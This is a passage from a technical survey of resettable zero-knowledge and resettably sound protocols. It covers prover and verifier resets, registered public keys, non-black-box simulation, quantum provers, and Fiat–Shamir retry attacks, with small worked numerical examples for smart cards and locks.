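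The last rule is necessary because V\* may refuse to open commitment A in one session, then reset the prover and open A properly. If W\* had forwarded the refusal, the original prover would have ended the session, and W\* could not get the answer it now has to give V\*. W\* therefore keeps the session for A open while V\* tries commitments B and C. As a result, W\* may have many sessions open at once, even if V\* finishes each of its own before starting the next. The original protocol must therefore be secure in simultaneous sessions, not just consecutive ones.

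W\* must also be allowed some sessions that begin with the same first message from the prover, because r₁ does not change after a reset. Canetti and colleagues check separately that their protocols are secure under this condition.

Many concurrent protocols lack a determining message, but a designer can add one. *Resettably-Sound Resettable Zero Knowledge in Constant Rounds* (Chongchitmate, Ostrovsky and Visconti, 2017) has the verifier commit to all its coins at the start, then prove in zero knowledge after each message that it used them. The adversary can reset the prover while it checks these proofs, so they must remain sound under resets. The conversion multiplies the number of rounds by a constant, and works for any concurrent zero-knowledge protocol in which cheating is infeasible for an efficient prover.

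### Witness indistinguishability

Canetti and colleagues prove that the five-message colouring protocol is resettable witness indistinguishable, a weaker property than resettable zero-knowledge. A protocol is witness indistinguishable if no efficient verifier can tell which of two valid witnesses the prover used. For example, if the prover shows that it knows a square root of 23 modulo 77, the verifier must not be able to tell whether the prover used 10 or 45. The resettable version requires this even when the verifier can reset the prover.

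The property can still protect the secret. Suppose an adversary could compute a square root of 23 modulo 77 from such proofs. Someone could pick a random root, say 10, and use it to give the adversary the proofs. The adversary cannot tell which root the prover used, so about half the time it would return a root other than 10 or −10, such as 45. The difference, 35, shares the factor 7 with 77. The adversary would have helped to factor the modulus, which is infeasible when the modulus is large enough.

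Witness indistinguishability guarantees nothing if a statement has only one witness. Even a prover that sends the witness to the verifier has this property, because there is no other witness to compare. A Schnorr public key, for example, has only one matching secret key. A designer should therefore check that the statement has several witnesses before relying on this property.

Canetti and colleagues could not prove that the protocol is resettable zero-knowledge because the verifier may refuse to open its commitment. Even in a single session, the simulator needs the verifier to open it. The simulator lets the verifier commit to its edges, sends commitments to meaningless colours, and waits for the verifier to reveal the edges. It then rewinds the verifier to just after the verifier's commitment and sends new commitments, with two different colours at the ends of each revealed edge. When the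 verifier opens the same edges again, the simulator can answer correctly.

With several sessions, the verifier can commit in session A, start session B, and use what it received in B to decide whether to open its commitment in A. To retry A, the simulator has to repeat B, which may contain session C. If each level of nesting doubles the work, thirty nested sessions require more than a billion runs. Witness indistinguishability avoids this problem because it does not need a simulator, and every protocol that is witness indistinguishable in one session remains so across many simultaneous sessions.

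The difficulty probably lies in the protocol as well as the proof. Canetti and colleagues expect that the protocol is not even concurrent zero-knowledge. They cite Alon Rosen's result that eight rounds are too few to prove any statement outside BPP in concurrent zero-knowledge with a black-box simulator, which can run and rewind the verifier but not analyse its program.

### The cost in rounds

To get full resettable zero-knowledge, Canetti and colleagues start from a concurrent protocol by Richardson and Kilian. Its first stage gives the simulator many chances to succeed. The security parameter, k, is a number that sets the strength of the protocol.

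1. The verifier commits to k random strings of k bits each.
2. For each of these strings in turn, the prover commits to a random string of its own, and the verifier then reveals its string.
3. The prover gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that the original statement is true or that at least one of its strings matches the verifier's.

An honest prover ignores the strings and uses its witness in the third step. A cheating prover has to guess one of the strings in advance, which it can do with probability at most k/2ᵏ. The simulator can see a string the verifier reveals, rewind the verifier, and commit to that string. It needs only one match among k, so it can choose a place to rewind that does not contain too many other sessions. The match is then its witness in the third step, where the witness-indistinguishable proof hides which witness was used.

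The original protocol has no determining message, since the verifier commits to the edges for the third step only after the first two steps are over. Canetti and colleagues move this commitment to the beginning. The graph for the third step does not exist at that point because it depends on later messages, so the verifier commits to random pairs of vertices. If a pair turns out not to be an edge, the prover uses a fixed edge instead. This makes the verifier less likely to pick a bad edge, so the number of shuffles rises from n × m to n³.

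The second step takes k exchanges, so it requires 256 messages when k = 128. Kilian, Petrank and Richardson later reduced the number of rounds for concurrent zero-knowledge to slightly more than (log k)², and the repair by Canetti and colleagues also works for this shorter protocol. Prabhakaran and Sahai (2002), in *Concurrent Zero Knowledge Proofs with Logarithmic Round-Complexity*, reduced the number for concurrent proofs further, to slightly more than log k, which nearly matches the known minimum for black-box simulators. Chongchitmate and colleagues achieve a constant number of rounds with a simulator that uses the verifier's program, but they must assume a strong form of program obfuscation.

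### Verifiers with public keys

A constant number of rounds is possible under more ordinary assumptions if verifiers register public keys before they interact with any prover. Micali and Reyzin (2001), in *Min-Round Resettable Zero-Knowledge In The Public-Key Model*, call this the bare public-key model because nobody has to check the keys. An adversary may register many keys, including meaningless ones, but cannot add any after the sessions begin. The method suits smart cards because only the terminals need to register, and there are fewer terminals than cards.

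The registered keys limit how many secrets the simulator has to extract. Each key has a matching secret, which the verifier has to prove it knows. The simulator rewinds the verifier to extract this secret, and can then complete every later session under the same key without rewinding. If an adversary registers a hundred keys, the simulator needs at most a hundred secrets, however many sessions the adversary runs. Without registration, the adversary could use a new secret in every session.

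In the protocol by Canetti and colleagues, the secret is the trapdoor of the commitment scheme that the prover uses to commit to its colours. A simulator that has the trapdoor can commit to anything and later open the commitments to the colours it needs. A real verifier also has the trapdoor, but it learns nothing because the commitments hide the colours perfectly. A cheating prover doesn't have the trapdoor, so it cannot change its colours after it sees the edges.

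A cheating prover might still try to construct its commitment from the verifier's, so that the colours fit edges it has not seen. To rule this out, Canetti and colleagues use commitments of different strengths. The prover's commitment has security parameter K and resists attacks of 2^(K^ε) steps, for some constant ε above 0. The verifier's commitment has the smaller parameter k = K^(ε/2), so an attacker can break it in 2ᵏ steps. An algorithm in the proof can therefore break the verifier's commitment by brute force in fewer steps than the prover's commitment withstands. A prover that exploited the verifier's commitment would thus provide a way to break its own. This technique can take a lot of computation because K may have to be much larger than k. If ε is 1/2, for example, setting k to 100 requires a K of 100 million.

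New verifiers can join later if provers wait before accepting their keys. Canetti and colleagues suggest waiting a couple of days if sessions take at most a couple of hours, so that every session in progress when a key is registered ends before anyone uses that key.

The verifier's secret creates a new risk, because a cheating prover might learn something about it in one session and use that to prove a false statement in another. Micali and Reyzin distinguish four levels of protection, depending on whether the prover has only one session per statement, several consecutive sessions, several interleaved sessions, or the power to reset the verifier. The original protocol is secure when the prover has consecutive sessions. Yung and Zhao, in *Constant-Round Concurrently-Secure rZK in the (Real) Bare Public-Key Model*, added protection for interleaved sessions without any checks on the registered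 keys.

The following table compares the number of messages. The last column gives the sessions in which false statements are still rejected.

| Setting | Property under prover resets | Messages | Cheating prover's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registration | Witness indistinguishable | 5 | Any number |
| No registration, protocol of 2000 | Zero-knowledge | Grows as a power of k | Any number |
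| No registration, shorter protocol | Zero-knowledge | About (log k)² | Any number |
| Registered keys | Zero-knowledge | 8 at first, later 5 and 4 | Consecutive |
| Registered keys, Yung and Zhao | Zero-knowledge | 4 or 5, depending on the assumptions | Interleaved |
| Registered keys with limited use, Micali and Reyzin | Zero-knowledge | 3 | Interleaved |

A protocol with a black-box simulator needs at least three messages, even with registered keys. Micali and Reyzin achieve this minimum by having the verifier set a limit on how often it will use its key and count the sessions. They consider this reasonable because the verifier is the more powerful party. However, restoring the verifier from a backup would also restore an old counter value, so the protocol suits only a verifier that can keep its state reliably.

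Most of these protocols translate the statement into a graph colouring, which is slow. Yung and Zhao also give a five-message construction that works directly with three-message proofs like Schnorr's. With practical pseudorandom functions, it needs only a small, fixed number of exponentiations, the main operation in such protocols, so a card could realistically run it.

Zhu and Deng (2024), in *Simultaneously resettable zero knowledge protocol in Public Key model*, require the prover to register a key too. Their protocol needs six messages when an adversary can reset either side, compared with 27 in a protocol from 2011. The result uses a weaker form of zero-knowledge and covers only statements that have an easily checked witness whether they are true or false.

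### Four ways to build a resettable identification card

A card has to convince a terminal that it belongs to its owner, which is easier than proving arbitrary statements in zero-knowledge. Bellare and colleagues describe four ways to do this under resets, three of which do not need resettable zero-knowledge.

**Signatures.** The terminal sends a random challenge, and the card signs it. The signature scheme must be deterministic and stateless, so the card signs without tossing coins or remembering earlier signatures. Otherwise an adversary could reset the card and obtain signatures on different challenges with the same coins or internal state. The usual definition of a secure signature does not cover this case, and for many schemes such signatures are enough to forge a new one. With a suitable scheme, the adversary's chance of impersonating the owner is at most its chance of forging a signature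 plus q/2ᵛ, where q is the number of challenges it has sent to the card and v is the length of a challenge in bits. The second term bounds the chance that the terminal picks a challenge the card has already signed. With 128-bit challenges, this term is below one in 10²⁶ even after a trillion queries. Suitable signature schemes exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

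**Encryption.** The card proves its identity by decrypting a random number that the terminal has encrypted. This is the protocol without coins from the previous section.

The terminal commits to its challenge, and the card derives its randomness from the commitment, as in the example with N = 77. A manufacturer can keep an existing protocol this way, but has to add a commitment, an opening and a pseudorandom function. The existing protocol also has to be secure in simultaneous sessions, and cryptographers have proved some schemes secure only in consecutive sessions.

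In the method based on resettable zero-knowledge, the card's public key is a statement that is hard to decide without the secret, and the card proves that the statement is true. For example, 23 is a square modulo 77 and 76 is not, but when the modulus is large, nobody knows how to tell such numbers apart efficiently without knowing its factors. The card does not have to prove that it knows a square root, so this method avoids the conflict between proofs of knowledge and resets. Bellare and colleagues recommend the version with registered keys because it needs fewer rounds.

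The security argument for this last method also shows why it needs zero-knowledge. If an adversary could reset the card and later impersonate its owner, anyone could test whether a number is a square by running the simulator in place of the card and letting the adversary attempt the impersonation. The adversary would succeed as often as with a real card if the number is a square, and would fail if it is not, because nobody can prove a false statement. This test would solve a problem that is supposed to be hard. A witness-indistinguishable proof has no simulator to replace the card, and Bellare and colleagues say it does not seem to be enough here.

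Signatures are usually the simplest choice for a new card. But the basic versions of these protocols protect only against an adversary that must finish using the card before it approaches the terminal. An adversary that can use the card during the impersonation can always relay messages between the card and the terminal. Bellare and colleagues do not count relaying as an attack, and their definition uses an identifier for each completed session to distinguish it from real impersonation. To be secure against an adversary with this access, the signature and encryption protocols need an additional challenge from the card.

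### Opponents with unlimited computing power

A pseudorandom function is secure only against opponents with limited computing power. An opponent with unlimited power could find the function's key, recompute the prover's coins and recover the secret. Derived randomness therefore cannot by itself provide statistical zero-knowledge, in which even such an opponent learns practically nothing.

Kiyoshima found that another method can provide statistical zero knowledge under resets if and only if witness encryption exists. In witness encryption, the public key is a statement. Anyone with a witness for the statement can decrypt the message, but if the statement is false, the message stays hidden. A verifier can encrypt a random number under the statement it wants to check. A prover with a witness decrypts the number and sends it back without using any randomness, while a prover whose statement is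 false can only guess. A complete protocol also has to prevent a dishonest verifier from learning something by sending a malformed message.

Assuming that one-way functions exist, Kiyoshima proves that resettable statistical zero-knowledge arguments for all of NP exist if and only if witness encryption for all of NP does. An argument is a proof whose soundness is guaranteed only against efficient cheating provers. Even resettable arguments that are only statistically witness indistinguishable, a weaker property, would provide witness encryption for all of NP. Researchers have built witness encryption only from strong assumptions, such as those behind program obfuscation, so a designer cannot expect to obtain such an argument by combining commitments and pseudorandom functions in a new way.

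The barrier applies to protocols for all of NP. For some number-theoretic statements, including whether a number is a square modulo N, resettable statistical zero-knowledge proofs exist without general witness encryption. Kiyoshima's impossibility result from the first section rules out such exceptions for commitments, so a device that must keep a committed value secret through resets has to rely on a limit to its opponents' computing power.

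## Protecting a verifier that can be reset, and then both parties

The repairs in the previous section protect a prover's secret from a verifier that resets the prover. A dishonest prover may also reset the verifier to make it accept a false statement. For example, a door lock without a battery might check the square-root proof and read its challenge bits from a fixed tape. A dishonest prover wants to convince the lock of the false statement that 76 has a square root modulo 77. The prover sends any number, sees that the first challenge is 1, and cuts the power. It then picks its answer in advance, say 9, and sends 73, because 73 × 76 and 9² both leave remainder 4 when divided by 77. The lock sends challenge 1 again, receives 9 and accepts the round. The prover can learn and prepare for each later challenge in the same way, so twenty rounds take at most twenty resets. Without resets, it would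 succeed about once in a million attempts.

The danger extends beyond small devices to virtual machines, which typically let an operator save a snapshot and return to it. Bitansky and Paneth give this example in *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique*.

### The definition of resettable soundness

Barak and colleagues define the attack by exchanging the roles in the definition of 2000.

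1. Draw several independent random tapes for the verifier, and keep them for the whole experiment.
2. Let a cheating prover P\* run as many sessions as it likes, up to some polynomial number. For each session, P\* picks a statement and one of the tapes, and the verifier's replies depend only on these and on the messages of that session.
3. P\* wins if the verifier accepts a false statement in any session.

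A protocol is resettably sound if P\* has only a negligible chance of winning. P\* may choose each statement based on what it has seen so far, whereas the definition of resettable zero-knowledge fixes the list of statements in advance. An attacker could also use this freedom to search for a true statement that the verifier rejects with a particular tape, even when the prover is honest. The definition therefore also requires the verifier to accept, except with negligible probability, whenever the attacker picks a true statement and follows the honest prover's instructions.

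As with ordinary protocols, a protocol with a resettable verifier is a proof if it withstands a cheating prover P\* with unlimited computing power, and an argument if it withstands only efficient cheating provers. Zero-knowledge keeps its ordinary meaning here because nobody resets the prover.

A protocol that protects the prover against resets may still leave the verifier vulnerable to them. Micali and Reyzin had already defined resettable soundness for verifiers with registered keys. They also showed, according to Barak and colleagues, that the resettable zero-knowledge protocols then known in that setting lacked this property.

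### Computing each challenge from the conversation

The lock fails because its challenge does not depend on what the prover sent. Barak and colleagues fix this with a verifier that keeps the secret key s of a pseudorandom function f on its tape. The verifier computes each challenge by applying f to the statement and all the messages so far. A prover that repeats its messages gets the same challenges, but if it changes a message, the next challenge looks freshly random. The challenge it saw after sending 36 therefore does not help it prepare for the one after sending 73.

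The method works for public-coin protocols with a constant number of rounds. In these protocols, the verifier sends only random strings and keeps no secrets. The method changes the honest verifier but not the honest prover. Zero-knowledge must hold against every verifier, so changing the honest one does not break it. An operator could therefore upgrade its terminals without replacing any cards.

To prove that the new verifier is sound, Barak and colleagues turn any resetting prover P′ into an ordinary cheating prover P″ that has a single session with the original verifier. Suppose that P′ sends m messages in total and that the protocol has c rounds. P″ runs P′ as a program and plays the verifier's part:

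- Before it starts, P″ picks c of the m positions at random.
- When P′ repeats an earlier opening of a session, P″ repeats the earlier challenge.
- When P′ sends something new at one of the chosen positions, P″ forwards it to the real verifier and passes the real challenge back.
- When P′ sends something new at any other position, P″ makes up a random challenge.

P′ cannot tell which challenges came from the real verifier. If P′ convinces the verifier in some session, P″ succeeds too, provided that it chose the positions at which the messages of that session first appeared. It does so with probability at least 1/mᶜ, which gives the bound

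chance of cheating with resets ≤ mᶜ × chance of cheating without resets,

apart from the small chance that someone can tell f from a random function.

Keeping the number of rounds small matters because c is an exponent in the bound. Suppose the chance of cheating without resets is 2⁻¹²⁸ and the prover sends 2³⁰ messages, about a billion. The bound is 2⁻⁹⁸ with one round and 2⁻³⁸ with three. With five rounds it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

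Some protocols with many rounds are insecure after this change. When the square-root proof runs for twenty consecutive rounds, a cheating prover can get a new challenge bit by changing its message, so it can retry each round separately and needs only about forty attempts in total, as with the fresh-coins resets in the first section. If the prover must send all twenty first messages together and the lock replies with twenty bits at once, the prover has to guess every bit correctly in the same attempt, which takes about a million attempts. With 128 copies in parallel, it would take about 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible.

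Running copies in parallel can also protect a protocol that has many rounds. Chung and colleagues describe a result of Pass, Tseng and Wikström that applies to any public-coin protocol. If the parties run enough copies in parallel and the verifier derives its challenges from the conversation, the protocol withstands resets for a statement fixed in advance.

When the prover may choose the statement during the attack, Barak and colleagues also require the original protocol to be an argument of knowledge. The security proof replaces f with a truly random function. A prover who succeeded only against f would then provide a way to distinguish the two functions, but using it requires detecting that the verifier accepted a false statement, and there may be no efficient way to do that. With an argument of knowledge, an extractor can find a witness for each statement the verifier accepts, and failure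 to find one indicates that the prover cheated.

Verifiers with secrets are harder to protect. *Post-quantum Resettably-Sound Zero Knowledge* (Bitansky, Kellner and Shmueli, 2021) explains where the proof breaks down. Suppose P″ forwards a message to the real verifier, and P′ later rewinds to the point after the reply and continues differently. P″ has only one session with the real verifier, so it has to produce the next reply itself. In a public-coin protocol it can do this by tossing coins, but otherwise it would need the real verifier's secret. Three-message protocols avoid this problem even if the verifier has secrets, because the verifier sends only one message.

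### Why a rewinding simulator breaks soundness

Sending 128 copies of the square-root proof at once prevents a resetting prover from cheating, but it also makes the simulator from the first section impractical, because the simulator would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to guess all the bits. Barak and colleagues proved that the same conflict arises in every protocol with a black-box simulator, which only runs and rewinds the verifier.

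Suppose that a protocol is resettably sound and has an efficient black-box simulator. A prover without a witness can then proceed as follows.

1. Start the simulator for the honest verifier, whose random tape is fixed. With a fixed tape, the verifier's replies are a function of the messages it receives.
2. Whenever the simulator needs the verifier's reply to some sequence of messages, restart the real verifier, send it that sequence, and give the reply to the simulator.
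3. When the simulator outputs a complete conversation, restart the verifier once more and send it the prover's messages from that conversation.

If the statement is true, the simulated conversation looks like a real one, so the verifier accepts. If the statement is false, resettable soundness ensures that the verifier almost certainly rejects. The cheating prover and the verifier are both efficient programs, so anyone can run them together on one machine as a fast randomised test of whether the statement is true. The problem is therefore in BPP, and the verifier could have solved it without a proof.

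For a problem outside BPP, a zero-knowledge simulator must succeed on some false statements, even though the definition only requires it to work on true ones. If it failed on every false statement, running it would reveal which statements are true, and the problem would be in BPP. A resetting prover can use the simulator to pass off as true the false statements on which it succeeds. The second section described a similar conflict between resettable provers and proofs of knowledge, where the extractor served as the attack.

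The barrier also implies an older theorem by Goldreich and Krawczyk, that only problems in BPP have constant-round public-coin arguments with black-box simulators, because the pseudorandom function would make any such argument resettably sound without changing its simulator. Every known simulator was black-box when they proved the theorem, so the previous subsection's construction seemed to apply to no interesting protocol.

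### A simulator that uses the verifier's program

A simulator has the verifier's program, but a resetting prover does not. *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier* (Barak, 2008), whose result was first published in 2001, uses this program as a trapdoor. Its basic protocol has three steps, in which n is the security parameter.

1. The prover sends z, a commitment to a string of 3n zeros.
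2. The verifier sends a random string r of n bits.
3. The prover gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that the original statement is true or that z is a commitment to a program that outputs r when its input is z.

An honest prover uses its witness for the original statement in the third step. A cheating prover has to commit to a program before it sees r. That program has at most one output on input z, so the output equals r with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 128, even a prover with unlimited computing power will almost never have a true statement to prove.

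Instead of committing to zeros, the simulator commits to the verifier's program, including the random coins it has chosen for the verifier. It then sends z to the verifier. The reply r is the output of the committed program on input z, so the second half of the statement in the third step is true. The program and the details of how the simulator made the commitment together form a witness, so the simulator can complete the proof by following the honest prover's instructions, without ever rewinding the verifier. The verifier cannot distinguish a commitment to its own program from a commitment to zeros, and the proof conceals which witness the simulator used.

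Checking the statement in the third step means running the verifier's program. Every verifier runs in polynomial time, but no single polynomial bounds them all, so ordinary proofs for NP cannot handle the statement. Barak uses a universal argument, a proof system for computations longer than any fixed polynomial, in which the prover's work depends only on the computation's actual running time. The basic protocol covers only verifiers with short programs, so he extends it to verifiers that carry any polynomial amount of outside information, while keeping a constant number of rounds and public coins.

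Barak and colleagues could therefore apply their pseudorandom function to it. The verifier now computes r from z with its secret key. A resetting prover can collect any number of pairs of z and r, but to cheat it must make z a commitment to a program that computes the verifier's r from that same z. The verifier's own program does this, but it includes the secret key, which the prover doesn't have. This gives a constant-round, resettably sound zero-knowledge argument for every statement in NP, if there are hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

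This argument is also useful for protecting provers. In the repaired protocols of the previous section, the verifier commits to its challenges and later opens the commitment. This prevents a resetting verifier from getting answers to two different challenges, but it also prevents an extractor from doing so. Barak and colleagues let the verifier reveal the challenges without opening the commitment, and prove in zero knowledge that they are the committed ones. The main prover checks this inner proof, and an adversary can reset the prover during the check, so the inner proof must be resettably sound. An extractor that has the prover's program can simulate the inner proof, reveal different challenges and compute the witness from the answers. A resetting verifier can't do this because it doesn't have the program.

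The same tool reduces the requirements of protocols with registered keys. With a resettably sound inner proof, these protocols no longer need two commitments of very different strengths, and ordinary hash functions are enough.

### Provers with unlimited computing power

All of these protocols are arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Proofs must be sound even against provers with unlimited power. Barak and colleagues proved that resettably sound zero-knowledge proofs exist only for problems in P/poly, the class that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. Few researchers expect P/poly to contain all of NP.

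The verifier's tape is finite, but a resetting prover can run as many sessions as it needs. Suppose the tape has 128 bits. An unlimited prover can list all 2¹²⁸ possible tapes and cross out those that do not match the verifier's replies. It keeps running sessions as long as it can find one that would remove at least 1% of the remaining tapes. Fewer than 9,000 such sessions would reduce the list to one tape, so the prover eventually runs out of them. The remaining tapes then agree so closely that the prover can almost always predict the verifier's next move, which makes the verifier effectively deterministic.

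A circuit with two tapes from the final list, s and r, built in can then decide whether a statement is true. It runs the zero-knowledge simulator with a verifier that uses s, and checks whether the resulting conversation would also convince a verifier that uses r. If the statement is true, the conversation almost certainly would. If the statement is false, the simulator is like a cheating prover without access to r, so it fails to convince that verifier. The tapes have to be built in because finding suitable ones may take unlimited computing power. The theorem therefore gives P/poly, although Barak and colleagues believe the true limit is BPP.

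Bitansky and Paneth point out that a designer can still get some protection against unlimited provers by running a resettably sound argument and an ordinary proof in sequence. The verifier accepts only if both convince it. An efficient prover that resets the verifier fails in the argument, and an unlimited prover that cannot reset it fails in the proof. The combination does not protect against an unlimited prover that can also reset the verifier.

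### Resettable soundness from programs that cannot hide their secrets

For a decade, every protocol that overcame the black-box barrier relied on Barak's technique or on non-standard assumptions. In 2012 Bitansky and Paneth developed a different technique using ideas from program obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but reveals nothing else about how it works. Barak and others had shown in 2001 that no obfuscator can work for all programs. They constructed a family of functions, each with a secret key k. Nobody can find k by requesting a function's outputs, but anyone who has a program for the function can compute k from that program.

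These functions suit the protocol because a resetting prover can only ask for their outputs, while the simulator has a program that computes them.

1. The verifier picks a function from the family and commits to its key k.
2. The parties compute the function on an input chosen by the prover. The prover learns only the output, and the verifier does not learn the input.
3. The prover gives a witness-indistinguishable argument that it knows k or a witness for the original statement.

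A cheating prover can reset the verifier to get the function's output for many inputs, but these outputs do not reveal k. The simulator wraps the verifier's program in code that feeds it inputs and collects the outputs. Together they form a program for the function, from which the simulator can compute k. A dishonest verifier might refuse to answer on some inputs, so Bitansky and Paneth use functions whose keys can be found even from a program that is sometimes wrong. Their protocol needs a constant number of rounds and relies on oblivious transfer, a standard building block of two-party computation, instead of collision-resistant hash functions.

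They also proved a converse. Any resettably sound zero-knowledge argument of knowledge can be used to build a function that replies as the honest verifier would to a statement that is hard to prove, and that outputs a secret bit when given a complete conversation the verifier accepts. Someone who can only query the function is in the position of a resetting prover and cannot produce such a conversation. But anyone who has a program for the function, however well obfuscated, can run the simulator with that program as the verifier and use the simulated conversation to get the bit. Every such protocol therefore yields a function that no obfuscator can protect.

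A year later, *Non-Black-Box Simulation from One-Way Functions And Applications to Resettable Security* (Chung, Pass and Seth, 2013) reduced the assumption to the existence of one-way functions, again with a constant number of rounds. Further work reduced the number of rounds to four.

### When an adversary can reset either party

An attacker may hold both of two cheap devices that identify themselves to each other. Protecting both devices is harder than combining the repairs that protect each one. To protect the prover, the verifier commits to its challenge at the start. But an adversary who acts as the prover and can reset the verifier can run the session until the verifier opens the commitment, read the challenge, and restart. The verifier's first message does not depend on anything the prover sent, so the verifier commits to the same challenge again, and the adversary can prepare for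 it. To protect the verifier, its challenge should depend on the prover's first message, but then the prover must make its random choice before the challenge is fixed.

Barak and colleagues had already protected both sides for witness indistinguishability, a weaker guarantee than zero-knowledge. They used ZAPs, two-message proofs invented by Dwork and Naor. The verifier sends all its random bits in the first message, so the prover learns nothing extra by resetting it. The prover derives its own random bits from that message. Whether both sides could be protected with full zero-knowledge remained open until Deng, Goyal and Sahai constructed a protocol in *Resolving the Simultaneous Resettability Conjecture and a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Strategy* (2009).

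The simulator must use the verifier's program, because a simulator that only rewinds would let a prover cheat. It must also handle a verifier that nests many sessions inside one another, which usually requires repeated rewinding. Earlier methods of using the verifier's program took exponential time when combined with such nested rewinding, but this simulator does not. The protocol still needs about n^ε rounds, where ε is a small positive constant.

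Registered keys remove the need for nested rewinding, as they did for resettable provers. *Resettable Cryptography in Constant Rounds*, by Deng, Feng and colleagues, uses them to protect both parties in a constant number of rounds. The verifier publishes two encryption keys but keeps the secret key for only one of them. In the soundness proof, one secret key is enough to simulate the verifier, so a prover that cheats successfully can be used to break encryption under the other key.

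Chung and colleagues replaced the ZAPs, whose known constructions need trapdoor permutations or number-theoretic assumptions, with protocols that need only one-way functions. They used earlier impossibility theorems to build these protocols. Kilian, Petrank and Rackoff had found a way to nest sessions of a four-message protocol so that no rewinding simulator can complete them all. A resetting prover has the same powers as such a simulator, so it can't complete them all either. If the parties run many copies of a four-message protocol in this nested order, with derived challenges, at least one copy stays sound under resets. Running more copies preserves witness indistinguishability, so the combined protocol can protect both sides. The protocols that Chung and colleagues needed to strengthen had more than four messages, so they used a related theorem in which each of many parallel verifiers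 may stop at random and accept.

The following table lists the main zero-knowledge results. In the column for rounds, n is the security parameter.

| Work | Who can be reset | Rounds | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues, 2001 | Verifier | Constant | Collision-resistant hash functions |
| Deng and colleagues, 2009 | Both | About n^ε | Hash functions, ZAPs and one-to-one one-way functions |
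| Deng and colleagues, 2011 | Both, with registered keys | Constant | Hash functions and trapdoor permutations |
| Bitansky and Paneth, 2012 | Verifier | Constant | Oblivious transfer |
| Chung and colleagues, early 2013 | Verifier | Constant | One-way functions |
| Chung and colleagues, late 2013 | Both | About n^ε | One-way functions |
| Chongchitmate and colleagues, 2017 | Both | Constant | Hash functions, one-way permutations and strong program obfuscation |

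A designer who has to protect both parties without registered keys thus has to choose between many rounds and a strong assumption.

### Provers with quantum computers

If an attacker can run the verifier's reply function as a quantum operation on a quantum computer, it can do more than reset the verifier many times. It can combine a huge number of different conversations in a single query, called a superposition. Bitansky and colleagues require soundness even against such queries. A lock that reads ordinary bits through a cable would not answer them, so a weaker definition that covers only ordinary resets could be enough for it. But it may be hard to guarantee that an attacker has only ordinary access.

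The classical proof does not carry over directly because P″ has to pick out one of the prover's messages and forward it, but a quantum query may contain every possible message, and measuring it disturbs the prover's state. Bitansky and colleagues have P″ measure one query at random, forward the result, and give the real verifier's reply whenever that message occurs again. A prover that succeeds must have given substantial weight to the message it eventually uses, so the measurement has a reasonable chance of finding that message without disturbing the prover too much. Pseudorandom functions that resist quantum queries therefore protect three-message and constant-round public-coin protocols, as in the classical case. The black-box barrier also still holds, with BPP replaced by BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently.

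In 2021 nobody knew of a constant-round public-coin zero-knowledge argument that was secure against quantum verifiers, so Barak's protocol did not help here. Bitansky and colleagues instead built a trapdoor from homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The verifier sends an encrypted random string u and returns a second string, v, if the prover submits u. It also sends an obfuscated program that accepts only an encryption of v. A prover cannot read u, so it never gets v, however often it resets the verifier. The simulator runs the verifier's code on the encrypted u and obtains an encryption of v. The final proof shows that the original statement is true or that the obfuscated program accepts some input. The protocol is secure if the learning with errors problem is hard for quantum computers and if homomorphic encryption for quantum computations exists.

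### Fiat–Shamir: retrying without a verifier

The Fiat–Shamir method removes the verifier from a public-coin protocol. The prover computes each challenge itself by applying a public hash function to the statement and the messages so far. It then publishes the whole conversation, and anyone can recompute the challenges and check the answers. This resembles the resettably sound verifier above, but the hash function has no secret key, so a cheating prover can try one first message after another on its own computer, where no terminal can count or slow its attempts. It can then publish only a successful one.

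Suppose that a cheating prover has a chance of 2⁻⁴⁰ of getting a challenge it can answer. In a conversation with a real verifier, it would succeed about once in a trillion sessions. With Fiat–Shamir, it can make 2³⁰ attempts, and its chance of at least one success is about

2³⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰,

or one in 1,024. At a million hashes per second, this takes eighteen minutes. After 2⁴⁰ attempts, which take less than two weeks at the same speed, its chance is about 63%. A designer should therefore multiply the error by the number of hashes an attacker can afford. To keep the chance of cheating below 2⁻⁴⁰ against 2⁸⁰ hashes, the error per attempt must be below 2⁻¹²⁰.

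This calculation is enough when there is only one challenge. With several rounds, the prover can also keep the rounds it has won and retry only the latest one. State-restoration soundness accounts for these retries. It requires that a prover using the fresh-coins resets of Ben-Sasson and colleagues, described in the first section, still has only a small chance of success within a limited number of moves. Changing a message before hashing it has the same effect as such a reset, because the new input gives an unrelated challenge.

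The number of rounds can greatly change how many attempts a cheating prover needs, even if the ordinary error stays the same. Suppose three versions of the square-root proof each use forty challenge bits, which gives an ordinary error of 2⁻⁴⁰. If all forty bits come in one challenge, a cheating prover needs about a trillion attempts. If they come in four challenges of ten bits, it needs about 1,024 attempts for each, or 4,096 in total. If they come one at a time, it needs about eighty in total. This last version is reasonable with a live verifier that nobody can reset, but worthless with Fiat–Shamir.

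The hash must also include the statement. Suppose that a non-interactive version of Schnorr's protocol hashes only the prover's first message. With p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2, a cheating prover picks 13 as its first message, and the hash gives the challenge 3. The prover then picks 5 as its answer and solves for a public key A such that 2⁵ and 13 × A³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. The solution is A = 8, for which both leave 9. The proof passes verification, although the prover never computed the secret key for 8. The same trick works against a resettable verifier that leaves the statement out of its pseudorandom function's input, because the prover can learn the challenge, reset the verifier and choose a new statement to match.

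Fiat–Shamir is not safe for every protocol, even with long challenges and a complete hash input. Barak's protocol is a counterexample. It is secure only if the prover cannot commit to a program that computes the challenge r from the commitment z, but Fiat–Shamir computes r with a public hash function, which is such a program. If the program fits into the commitment, a cheating prover can commit to the hash function with the statement built in. The challenge is then the output of the committed program, which gives the prover a witness for the final proof and lets it "prove" any false statement on the first attempt.

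## Signatures, encryption and non-interactive proofs on restored machines

Signatures, encryption and many modern proofs have no verifier who picks a challenge. A server signs a message or encrypts a file by itself, and others check or decrypt the result later. Restoring the server from a snapshot can still expose its secrets, because a new message can take the place of the second challenge.

### Two signatures with one nonce

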